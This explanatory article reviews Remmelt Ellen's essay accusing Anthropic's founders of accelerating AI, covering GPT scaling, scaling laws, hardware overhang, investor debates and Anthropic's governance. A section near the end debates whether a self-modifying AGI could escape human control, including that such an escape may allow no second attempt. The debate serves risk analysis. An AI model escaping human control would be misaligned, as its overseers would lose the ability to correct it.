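# Remmelt Ellen's critique of Anthropic researchers as "moderate accelerationists"

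## What the post claims and how it argues that Anthropic's founders sped up AI

"Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists" is an essay that Remmelt Ellen posted in early September 2025 on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two online forums where people worried about advanced AI discuss what to do about it. Ellen is an organiser of AI Safety Camp, a programme that helps newcomers start research on AI risk. He argues that the founders of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sped up AI development, first at OpenAI and then at their own firm, and that the safety reasons they gave for doing so were flawed. Much of the essay depends on his belief that nobody can keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI here means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do.

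In 2021, Dario Amodei and a group of other researchers left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives and founded Anthropic, a competitor that promised to put safety first. People who worried about AI risk supported it from the start. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who both donate to AI safety work, invested in the first round. Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX invested $500 million about a year later for non-voting shares, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours directed engineers to jobs there. Anthropic has presented itself as more responsible than the other leading AI firms ever since (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, September 2026). Ellen asks whether the founders' conduct ever justified that reputation.

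Remmelt Ellen uses "moderate accelerationists" to mean people whose choices greatly speed up AI development or lock it in, and who defend those choices with unsound arguments about safety. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* uses "accelerationists" in the ordinary sense, for people who believe humanity should expand AI's capabilities as quickly as possible, without much regard for safety worries or regulators. One commenter found Ellen's title confusing because it brought to mind either effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that openly wants the fastest possible AI development, or the older idea of hastening society's collapse to bring on some utopia. Ellen answered that he meant neither, and that the researchers "obviously had safety concerns and tried to delay releases". He added his definition to the introduction after the commenter pointed out that the post had none. Because the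 definition depends on the effects of people's choices rather than their intentions, it can apply to people who sincerely care about safety. Ellen still has to show both that there was a speed-up and that the reasons for it were bad.

He brings five charges:

1. The group scaled GPT, OpenAI's line of language models, before leaving to found Anthropic. (To scale a model is to make it more capable by increasing its size, its training data and the computation that goes into training.)
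2. They then founded another company to develop AGI and competed on capabilities.
3. They lobbied for policies that kept Anthropic's accountability for safety to a minimum.
4. They built ties with AI weapons contractors and the US military.
5. They promoted cheap fixes for speculative risks over existing dangers that would cost a lot to address.

Ellen does not give these equal weight. He calls his conclusion overdetermined, meaning that it would hold even without many of the details. He argues that scaling GPT and founding a rival each shortened timelines (the wait until AGI arrives) so much that nothing else the group did could compensate. This follows only if the safety benefits were small, which he mostly asserts rather than argues. He skips the technical safety agendas because in his view they carry "little to no weight", and he sees no groundbreaking safety progress at Anthropic or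 before it. He also thinks the whole aim of controlling AGI is intractable. If he is right about that, no amount of safety research could make up for a lost year, and the rest of his case is hardly needed. Readers who disagree still have to weigh the speed-up against what the research achieved, and Ellen gives them little help with that.

Ellen writes that the post is "not a balanced analysis" and that Anthropic's staff already make their own case well enough on the forums. He leaves out their other contributions, which he says feels unfair. He focuses on eight OpenAI collaborators who went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic, especially Amodei, partly because reporters have covered him most. He also concedes that his account wrongly makes GPT look like the work of the safety-minded group alone. Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling work, Alec Radford co-led it with Amodei, and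 Sam Altman ran the company.

### From backflips to GPT-3

Ellen relies on long excerpts from *Empire of AI* (2025), journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, for the history. In a reply, an Anthropic employee disputed the book's reliability on Anthropic. Papers also document several steps in the story, so readers can check parts of Hao's account and parts of Ellen's reading of it.

The first paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach software agents tasks for which nobody could write down a scoring rule. They showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A neural network then learned a reward function $\hat r$ that would explain the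 choices, on the assumption that

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2, and the sums add up the estimated reward for what the agent sees ($o$) and does ($a$) in each clip. Meanwhile, the agent trained to maximize this estimated reward. The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and it taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human time. Of the co-authors, Amodei and Tom Brown later co-founded Anthropic, Paul Christiano became one of its trustees, and Jan Leike joined its staff.

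Ellen quotes the abstract of the RLHF paper and concludes that Christiano and colleagues cared about making agents useful at low cost. That describes the abstract fairly, but in the introduction they link the difficulty of specifying goals to concerns about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems, and call the ability to communicate our actual objectives a significant step towards addressing those concerns. Ellen also infers motive from the GPT-3 abstract, which he contrasts with a 2021 paper co-written by Timnit Gebru, then at Google. That paper opens with the question of how big is too big, and Ellen says that careful safety researchers write this way. But abstracts are written to promote results, and the RLHF paper shows that an abstract can be very misleading about the researchers' motives.

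RLHF mattered for GPT because Amodei wanted to use it beyond toy settings. In Hao's account, he told her in 2019 that he needed a language model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values". Radford had just built GPT-1, which learned from a few thousand books by predicting the next word, and the two worked together on a larger model, GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI's *Better Language Models and Their Implications* presented it in February 2019 as a system that wrote coherent paragraphs and could do some translation and summarisation without task-specific training. OpenAI held back the full model because it feared malicious use. Amodei co-wrote the accompanying paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, with five others. The paper reports that GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline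 systems on a question-answering test without using the test's roughly 127,000 training examples.

The third document is the one Ellen finds most reckless. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and measured their loss, that is, how badly they predict the next piece of text. Loss fell along smooth power laws. For computation $C$, optimally spent, the fit was

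$$L(C) = (C_c/C)^{0.050}$$

where $C_c$ is a constant, so that every tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 11%. The exponent is tiny. What made the result useful was its regularity over many orders of magnitude, since a laboratory could now estimate what a much larger model would gain before paying for it. The paper also contained advice on how to spend the money: put most of any extra computation into a larger model, and only a little into more data. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research, Brown helped build the models, and Amodei provided guidance. That makes four of the seven people whom Ellen counts as Anthropic's founding team. He grants that the work had scientific interest, but says that so did increasing the rate of fission reactions, and that anyone who publishes such results is acting as a capabilities researcher.

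GPT-3 followed within months. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia V100 chips, at a time when a few dozen counted as large-scale. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train a single model on all ten thousand at once. Many colleagues doubted it would work, and some argued that scaling gradually would be more measured and predictable. Amodei insisted, and Sutskever, Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, supported him. Soon afterwards, Amodei became vice-president of research.

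*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-3, confirms Amodei's role but not the argument in the office. According to its list of contributions, "Dario Amodei designed and led the research", while Kaplan and McCandlish had predicted that a giant model would keep improving and used the scaling laws to decide its size. Jack Clark, later Anthropic's policy chief, led the analysis of ethical impacts. The first two authors, Brown and Benjamin Mann, both went on to found Anthropic. The paper matches Hao's account less closely on the chips. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022) also gives ten thousand V100s, which at full speed would have finished the job in about 13 days, but it cites the GPT-3 paper for its description of the training run, and Brown and colleagues write only that they used "part of" a Microsoft cluster. Amodei may well have asked for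 every chip, as Hao writes, without getting them all.

GPT-3 showed that size alone could give a model a new kind of flexibility. It could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. On the trivia test TriviaQA, it scored 71.2% this way, ahead of systems that researchers had trained specially for such questions. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a workshop whose participants found it remarkable that scale had been enough. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

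Ellen says the GPT-3 abstract reads like the start of a recipe. The body of the paper supports him better than the abstract does, because it gives the layer counts, batch sizes, learning rates, mixture of training data and total computation for eight sizes of model. He dates the paper to December 2020 and says the harm was done by then, because OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June. The paper came out in May, before that launch, so the correct date makes his case stronger. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) counted about 700 citations to the GPT-3 paper by the spring of 2021.

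Ellen sums up the whole climb with three multiples. He says it was reckless to scale data by 100 times, parameters by 1,000 times and computation by 10,000 times "over just three years". OpenAI gave figures for GPT-1's data and computation when it announced the model, which Longterm Wiki dates to June 11, 2018. Brown and colleagues supply the remaining numbers. (A petaflop/s-day is what a machine doing a million billion operations a second gets through in a day.)

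| | GPT-1 | GPT-3 | Multiple | Ellen's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | about 5 GB | 570 GB | about 114 | 100 |
| Parameters | about 100 million | 175 billion | about 1,750 | 1,000 |
| Computation, petaflop/s-days | 0.96 | 3,640 | about 3,800 | 10,000 |
| Time between them | | | just under 2 years | 3 years |

The data figure is accurate, and the parameter figure is somewhat low. Computation grew less than half as much as he says, but over two years instead of three. His numbers work out to growth of about 22-fold a year and those in the documents to about 60-fold, so the pace was faster than the one he calls reckless.

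Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-1 gives a large multiple partly because GPT-1 was so small. OpenAI trained it for a month on a single machine with eight processors. Comparing GPT-3 with what other companies had built by early 2020 better shows how far the group pushed the field. Brown and colleagues list earlier models by other teams with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. GPT-3 was ten times the size of the largest, and took nearly ten times the computation of Google's 11-billion-parameter T5. That is a big jump, but the field was already growing quickly.

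### The reasons for scaling

Ellen attributes three rationales to the group. One was that scaling was inevitable, since another company would soon scale GPT if they did not. Ellen responds that no other company was about to. He says Google refrained from training on copyrighted text, and that a library-sized training corpus was unheard of. He cites Hao's account of Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, who after GPT-3 urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model but could not persuade Google's leaders until ChatGPT frightened them in late 2022. DeepMind did shift resources after GPT-3, but Meta's leaders turned their own researchers down. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have received a billion dollars without clearly explaining what the technology would be good for. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, nobody else spent without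 limit on scaling before ChatGPT.

The GPT-3 paper contradicts the claim about Google's data. Brown and colleagues cite Google's T5 work for Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web that also supplied most of GPT-3's text, and most of what is on the web is copyrighted. Their table of training runs lists 1,000 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for T5 and 300 billion for GPT-3. Hao's reporting is the evidence that Google instead lacked the will to spend ten times more on one model. Hao also treats ChatGPT as the major turning point, and OpenAI released it almost two years after Amodei's group had left. Ellen can reply that there would have been no ChatGPT without GPT-3, which is plausible, but the group would still share responsibility with the people who stayed and launched ChatGPT.

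Ellen also argues that GPT-2 helped OpenAI get funding. According to Hao, Bill Gates was the last holdout against Microsoft's first billion-dollar investment in OpenAI, and researchers swayed him just enough by demonstrating an enlarged GPT-2 to him in April 2019. Ellen conjectures that without GPT-2, OpenAI might not have had the investment or the computing power for GPT-3, and might even have folded, since it was a nonprofit paying very high salaries.

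Ellen's most important number is a guess. He writes that OpenAI's existence brought forward a product like ChatGPT by, "I guess, at least a few years". The papers establish who built what and when, and Hao's book is the source for who wanted to go faster and who held back, but neither gives the size of the speed-up. Ellen's guess is also about OpenAI as a whole, and he extends it to Amodei's group by saying that they removed most of the bottlenecks. The list of models in the GPT-3 paper gives some reason to think the figure is too high. The largest published language models grew more than tenfold between GPT-2 in early 2019 and Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model in early 2020. If other companies had kept up that rate, they would have reached GPT-3's size about a year after OpenAI did. But Hao doubts that they would have paid for it, and they would still have had to turn a large model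 into a popular chatbot. Commenters under the post disagreed with Ellen about how much the timing mattered.

The second rationale was to scale first to make the models safe. According to Hao, Amodei argued inside OpenAI that the company should enlarge its language model as fast as possible but delay releasing it, because a lead over less careful competitors would give OpenAI time for safety work. Ellen replies that the lead was never going to last, because OpenAI's researchers published their work as academics do, and each paper or demonstration alerted rivals. Connor Leahy, then an independent programmer, used the published methods to train his own version of GPT-2. Clark delayed the release of GPT-2's code by about nine months. The plan failed outright with GPT-3, which OpenAI quickly turned into a commercial product, and Amodei apparently felt that Altman had misled him. This is the most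 convincing part of Ellen's case, because the plan depended on secrecy and on restraint by executives, but Amodei's own team published the training details.

Ellen argues less convincingly that the time added little safety anyway. He considers RLHF's effects on GPT superficial, and thinks customers and government agencies would have forced any company to do much the same. His example is Microsoft, which reined in its chatbot Sydney after a rushed release and a public outcry. But Microsoft acted only after the release, and RLHF was already available to anyone by then, so the example is weak evidence of what would have happened if nobody had developed it.

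Ellen extends the complaint to interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, which Chris Olah pursued at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He objects to people presenting this research as a solution to inscrutable models while their colleagues made the models larger and more inscrutable, though he does not object to the research itself. He calls this "tractability-washing", a term he borrows from the commentator Liron Shapira. In his view, everyone else concerned about AI risk could not tell whether to help or to object, because people they trusted were doing the scaling. They would have recognised it as reckless if Meta had done it.

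The third rationale concerns hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that AI developers have not yet used and that could allow a sudden jump in capability once they do. According to this argument, if research goes slowly while chips improve, somebody will eventually apply all that hardware to AI at once, so it is better to use it as it becomes available. Ellen quotes Christiano, who recalls this as a common motivation in OpenAI's early days and thinks in hindsight that the effect was real. Christiano guesses that it outweighs all the additional direct work the safety community would have done if AI progress had been slower. In a related argument, Altman's essay "Planning for AGI and Beyond" says that short timelines with a slow takeoff might be the safest combination. A slow takeoff is a gradual passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Christiano and Clark reviewed a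 draft of the essay.

Ellen's best objection is that the supply of hardware is not fixed. When OpenAI used more chips, Microsoft built more data centres and Nvidia raised production, so the effort to use up the overhang helped to create more hardware. He adds that anybody in a race could give the same justification. Altman argued for using the chips that existed, then asked the United Arab Emirates to fund the manufacture of many more. Ellen also says that Brown, just before he left OpenAI, was in late-stage talks about cheap access to a new supercomputer from a start-up called Fathom Radiant. Ellen's source for this is his own conversations with one of the start-up's chief executives. His last objection is that the rationale assumes AGI is inevitable or desirable, even though governments have banned technologies before. This will persuade mainly those who already think a ban is possible.

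The quoted passages do not adequately address the point about supply. If chipmakers respond strongly to demand, scaling early leaves the world with more hardware and less time. If they respond weakly, Christiano is right that scaling early makes a later jump somewhat smaller. Ellen does not estimate how strong the response was, and Christiano presents his own view of the net effect as a guess.

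## The replies from Anthropic's defenders, and whether the speed-up was worth it

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, gave the bluntest denial. He commented on the post that he had joined the company in 2021 because he thought it an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well for humanity, and that he still thought so. He called many of Ellen's factual claims wrong and the essay one-sided and uncharitable. He said that, in his experience, neither Karen Hao nor Max Tegmark is a reliable source on Anthropic. Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, is one of Ellen's sources on the company's lobbying. Hatfield-Dodds and Ellen also disagree on more basic matters, such as whether Anthropic has published any important safety research. But Hatfield-Dodds did not list the errors, saying he lacked the time for a detailed response.

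His complaint about Hao does limited damage to Ellen's critique, because it concerns her reporting on Anthropic, and Ellen uses her book mainly for events at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020. The GPT-3 paper supports her account of who led the work there and leaves only the number of chips in doubt. The complaint matters more for a passage Ellen quotes, in which Hao writes that Anthropic came to differ from OpenAI in style but not in substance. An employee of several years is well placed to dispute such a sweeping judgement.

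Ellen invited corrections because he had relied mostly on public information, and commenters supplied several. The investor Jaan Tallinn pointed out that Bankman-Fried's money came after Anthropic's first round, and that Tallinn had joined only later rounds at DeepMind, for about 1% of the company. Ellen fixed both errors. He also added a note that 80,000 Hours lists only Anthropic jobs with some connection to safety, updated the number of trustees who help choose Anthropic's board, and reworded a line on surveillance of Palestinians that seemed to call all Israelis settlers. These changes don't affect his account of how GPT grew, but another change weakens one of his arguments. Ellen had written that new technologies "can be banned", and a commenter objected that he had little evidence that this applied to AI. He changed the sentence to say that societies have banned technologies before,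 and explained that he saw at least "some tiny likelihood" that a ban on AGI would have been possible. If the chance was tiny, this argument does little to rebut people who thought that AGI was coming anyway.

### What an insider's word is worth

Hatfield-Dodds offered his own conduct as evidence. Before he joined Anthropic, and again when new policies came up, he wrote down things that would make him quit. These include a conclusion that Anthropic was on balance bad for the world, and a severe or wilful violation of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. He also resolved not to count his pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. He has seen a lot of non-public information and still works there.

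This shows that a well-informed person who had thought in advance about leaving decided to stay. Outsiders cannot learn from it which of Ellen's claims are wrong, because the reasons are private. Selection is also a problem, because people who lose faith in Anthropic tend to leave, so its current employees will mostly vouch for it.

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure within the organisation to "set aside what matters most", Gizmodo reported. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as careful. Ellen gives a similar account.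 The computer scientist Cal Newport reported in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. People with inside knowledge of Anthropic disagree about it, so an outsider cannot settle the matter by deferring to them.

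Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy also tested Hatfield-Dodds's written lines. The company dropped its commitment to pause but lowered none of its existing safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A critic on the forum asked what could count as a violation if this did not. Hatfield-Dodds replied that updating a policy and violating it are completely different actions, and that following the old version would not have led to good outcomes. He wrote that knowingly misleading content in a risk report would cross his line, as would retaliation against someone who reported non-compliance. These examples cover dishonesty and skipped procedures. A weakening that the board approved openly would have to cross one of his other lines, such as losing trust in the leadership, and those depend on his own judgement.

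### Would Anthropic have existed anyway?

Tallinn, who upvoted the post, often hears that people worried about AI should not invest in it. He said his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him Anthropic would probably have taken venture capital from the start, as several other OpenAI offshoots did. He also argued that his giving grows with his wealth, and that the world needs that giving more if AI progresses quickly.

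Ellen thought that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up without Tallinn and Moskovitz. Tallinn was certain that it would not, and said it might even have got a better valuation. He had the impression that the founders did not want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. It is impossible to tell from Anthropic's own history who is right, because the largest investment in the next round came from Bankman-Fried, whom Ellen also counts as an ally of the safety community. But investors did fund comparable companies, and Ellen came to think that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

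Ellen's better argument is that Anthropic could have lost much of its support base if the whole safety community had refused to support another AGI company. Tallinn conceded that pointing to sympathetic investors may have helped Anthropic with early recruiting, though he was unsure. Ellen acknowledged that refusing would also have alienated the founders and lost the community whatever influence it had over them.

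Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime contributor to these forums, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He wanted to avoid signalling approval of its plans, to keep out of activities that he thinks raise the risk of extinction, and to avoid a financial stake that might bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn conceded that his critics had a fair point under functional decision theory, by which he loosely meant asking which policy everyone in a similar position should follow, instead of what one person's act would change. Dai did not rely on this argument, because he suspects that different people's decisions are hardly correlated, so one investor's refusal would not mean that others refuse too.

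These reasons hold even if Tallinn is right that the money made no difference. Ellen also argued that investing in an AI company looks like an endorsement and can make it socially harder to criticise the company later. He suggested that Tallinn publish any concerns before investing, so that engineers considering a job there could read them. Tallinn agreed that the signal was a problem and said it had given him pause at the time, but a world in which he had declined to invest did not seem obviously better to him.

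Tallinn himself named a weakness in the plan to spend the returns on safety. He cannot easily sell shares in a private company, so his policy "does not work too well" if timelines are very short, though he thinks his giving matters most when progress is fast. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he makes about half of his donations, raised its grants from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, by Ellen's count. A stock market listing would make his shares easier to sell, and Fortune reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing for one. Whether the money arrives in time to be useful depends on how long AGI takes, and Ellen accuses Anthropic of shortening that time.

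### Staying at the frontier

Another commenter defended the broader strategy of having people who worry about AI risk work on the most capable models. The commenter argued that if they all refuse to work on capabilities, the main effect is that the remaining researchers care less about the risk, and the slowdown is secondary. This leaves open how much time the slowdown would have to save to justify leaving the work to less concerned researchers.

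Ellen asked what specific difference it had made that the people who scaled GPT were voicing concern about AI risk at the time. The commenter conceded that releasing GPT-3 "clearly accelerated timelines with no direct safety benefit". They then used OpenAI's old rationale about hardware overhang to argue that it was good that GPT-3 and GPT-4 came early, while admitting that Ellen could accuse them of shifting the goalposts.

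Ellen repeated his point that the boom after ChatGPT had increased the supply of chips, and added that he did not know how to model the effect soundly. The commenter accepted that AI chips were further along because of the boom, but still thought that earlier language models mean shorter timelines and a slower takeoff. The commenter preferred that trade-off because a slow takeoff gives researchers more time to work with systems that are nearly AGI.

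This argument has some merit. A sudden jump from overhang requires existing chips that nobody is yet using for large models, and a boom can keep that reserve small even while the total number of chips grows. But a fast takeoff could also happen if AI systems sped up AI research, and more hardware would then make the acceleration worse. The commenter did not discuss this possibility. Without some estimate of which cause matters more, it is hard to say whether scaling early made takeoff slower.

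The commenter said that worrying a lot about faster timelines seems to go with strong pessimism about the practical safety work that frontier companies are best placed to do. Ellen agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement. He objected only to calling the view peculiar, since Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that AGI will cause extinction, and Timnit Gebru, who works on AI's present harms, both reject the companies' approach for very different reasons. The commenter did not think Gebru should count, because she does not believe in the extinction risk. Ellen answered that the engineering standards she wants, under which developers define what a system is for and test it for that use, would also reduce that risk.

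By the end, the commenter had also called it "definitely fair" to say that Anthropic's leaders had advanced timelines significantly. The commenter was defending ordinary recruits, who they argued have very little effect on timelines and a relatively much larger possible effect on safety. Ellen had already written that his critique probably doesn't cover people who joined Anthropic later. The defence of the founders, whom it does cover, therefore rests on the overhang argument and whatever good comes from having careful people in charge.

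Ellen puts yearly investment in AI at more than $600 billion, against less than $0.2 billion for safety. A third commenter inferred that doubling the safety effort is far easier than noticeably affecting the rest. This is a good reason for an individual to do safety research, but a weaker defence of people who found a frontier company, because they add to both safety work and the rest of AI investment. The commenter was unsure whether Anthropic did more good than harm. Another commenter agreed that successful safety work will most likely come from people close to the best models, but added that Ellen could still be right that nothing groundbreaking has come of it so far.

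### Can anyone control AGI?

Ellen believes that nobody can keep AGI safe, with current methods or any others. He has in mind a fully autonomous system that keeps learning and manufactures its own parts. Such a system keeps changing as it interacts with its surroundings, and the changes can have harmful effects. To stay in control, people or some mechanism built into the system would have to track and correct those effects. Ellen argues that any controller is fundamentally limited in how much it can track and correct, so the harm accumulates. He also thinks that, over the long run, the changes tend towards a planet on which humans cannot survive. He asks for a sound reason to believe, with acceptably high probability, that control would hold for at least hundreds of years.

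His opponent in the thread replied that nobody will get such a guarantee, and that nobody has a guarantee that a language model will learn grammar either, yet in practice the models learn it very reliably. The commenter argued that an AGI that accepts correction and does not kill people is a coherent target, and one that existing AIs understand. Ellen agreed that developers can train a language model to correct its outputs when people tell it to, but denied that they could build in anything that would hold a fully autonomous system to that target.

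The grammar comparison shows that reliability does not need a proof, but it is less reassuring about rare disasters. Developers can learn from a model's grammatical mistake and try again, whereas a mistake that lets an AGI escape control may not allow a second attempt. Ellen's argument also has a gap. Even if it works, it applies to systems that run themselves and build their own hardware for centuries. People might keep AI from reaching that point, and his short statement of the argument in the thread does not show that they won't.

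One participant hoped for a middle way, in which frontier AIs help researchers prove guarantees about neural networks, though people would first have to know what guarantee to ask for. The first commenter wanted to see a proof for something simple, such as syntax, before believing this could work.

### Joining despite the risk

Joe Carlsmith shares much of Ellen's pessimism but chose to work at Anthropic. His *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) explains why he was leaving a major funder of AI safety work to help design the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He sees a double-digit percentage chance that the kind of technology Anthropic builds will destroy humanity's entire future, and says Anthropic could play an important part in that. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities. The best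 available plan, he says, is to get lucky or have weaker AIs solve the problem, under commercial pressure and without the chance to learn from fatal mistakes. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company attempt to build it.

Carlsmith also grants Ellen's central factual claim. He writes that Anthropic's researchers have "played a meaningful role in accelerating capabilities", and cites Amodei's work on the early GPT models as an example. But he does not think it follows that Anthropic should shut down alone. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else will otherwise do it, and some of the others say they will go ahead whatever anyone does. This also answers the policy argument that Tallinn conceded to his critics, since an example of restraint has no effect on developers who will not follow it. Carlsmith does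 think Anthropic should support efforts to stop everyone, and that a time may come when it should drop out of the race by itself.

As for his own choice, he accepts that, to a first approximation, joining a harmful institution makes it more effective at doing harm, but he thinks particular jobs can be exceptions, including those of at least some people at AI companies. He is wary of any case for joining that depends on Anthropic giving up a lot of money to do the right thing. One reader found the post incredible because it read to them as a full justification for not working there. But his conclusion follows if the race will go on regardless and the job itself reduces the danger. The argument is harder to apply to the people who founded the company or scaled GPT-3, because it assumes a race that they helped start.

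### How far the safety work has come

Both sides named practical safety work as the crux, so its results matter more than anyone's intentions. Ellen was dismissive of them in his essay. He wrote that interpretability research, including Anthropic's, had not got past mapping what small parts of a network do on artificially limited inputs, and that it misses how a model's outputs affect the world.

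Some people who think better of this work also doubt that it will be enough. The commenter who agreed that progress will come from people close to the best models did not expect the companies' practical methods to solve the technical problem by themselves. The commenter thought that finding some concepts inside a model falls far short of certifying that its intentions are good, and that certifying this will take new theory that researchers can apply to deep learning immediately.

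Carlsmith spent much of the year before his move working out the plan he considers most promising. He rates it more highly than some of its prominent critics do, but calls it "nowhere near good enough" and writes that thinking it through in detail made him more pessimistic. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave an estimate of the danger that was hardly more reassuring, which Newport reported almost a year later.

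These judgements concern how much remains to be done and do not measure what the research has achieved. They still weaken the defenders' argument that early language models would give careful people time to learn how to make later ones safe. Even if that time has helped, it has not yet produced a plan that Carlsmith would trust. But his view does not support Ellen's stronger claim that control is impossible. He wants everyone to hold off building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely, which makes sense only if such understanding is possible.

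## Whether Anthropic kept its early promises and accepts outside limits

The case for having careful people at the frontier of AI depends on them staying careful when it costs them money, or on somebody being able to make them. Ellen doubts both, arguing that Anthropic gave up its early caution about releasing models, that nobody can trust its board to restrain its leaders, and that the company lobbied against laws that might have done so.

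### The frontier pledge

*Core views on AI safety* (2023) is Anthropic's fullest early statement of its intentions. The company wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and started to deploy it only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. But the company also wrote that a major reason it existed was to do safety research on frontier models, since some dangers might appear only in near-human-level systems and some safety methods work only on large models. It admitted that this created a difficult trade-off, because safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

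This falls short of a promise never to release the best model. The claim that Anthropic made such a promise rests on what two people understood from Amodei. According to a commenter under Ellen's post, the investor Dustin Moskovitz sincerely believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier, and said so in a statement that has since disappeared. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, recalled a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. By Gwern's account, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to go further before catching up.

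In April 2023, a month after the *Core views*, TechCrunch reported on a leaked pitch to investors. Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a "frontier model" ten times more capable than the strongest AI then available. It expected training to take about $10^{25}$ operations, roughly 30 times what GPT-3 needed. Ellen thought this egregious, and worse because people in the safety community had to learn of it from a journalist. The pitch contradicts Moskovitz's version of the policy. It is compatible with Gwern's, under which Anthropic could build such a model and not release it, though investors would presumably have expected the company to sell something in return for their money.

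The commenter listed several possible explanations. Moskovitz and Gwern may have read too much into Amodei's words, or Amodei may have expressed himself badly or later changed his mind. He may also have chosen vague words to reassure an important backer without committing himself, lied outright, or confused himself. The commenter thought that even careless wording was serious from someone raising huge sums to build dangerous technology, and that it should make people more sceptical of Amodei's other reassurances. Anthropic employees had told the commenter that this was never an explicit commitment, though it might have described the company's "de facto strategic priorities at the time".

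Gwern pointed out that the first two Claude releases fit the policy people remember, and Anthropic's own account of 2022 fits it too. Anthropic probably did have a practice of holding back, which may have lost it an early lead in chatbots, and it ended the practice without an announcement. The recollections don't show whether Amodei changed his mind or had been deliberately vague.

Ellen's examples of the change are mild. In July 2023, Anthropic offered a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 100,000 tokens, about three times the size of ChatGPT's. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which programmers liked, and in October it released a clumsy agent that could operate a computer. Ellen grants that none of these was a major advance and that one could argue Anthropic had kept its original commitments. Ellen conceded too much if the EA Forum post *What could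 be more topical on the EAF* is right that Anthropic itself described Claude 3 Opus and later models as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

By late 2026 Anthropic's models were no longer second-best. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first overall in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), which used internal company data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. In that respect the company still follows its 2023 policy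 on publishing.

Anthropic's business plan is harder to reconcile with that policy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the document that Anthropic filed in October before a planned stock market listing. By his account, the core plan is to "close the loop", so that AI improves AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. This is much stronger support than Ellen's own examples for his charge that Anthropic competes on capabilities. Whether Anthropic also broke a promise depends on what was said in private conversations.

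### The trust and the board

Ellen wrote that the most anyone could hope for was oversight by Anthropic's board or by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has seats for five people with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that trustees hold special Class T shares that let them elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors. According to Anthropic, sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

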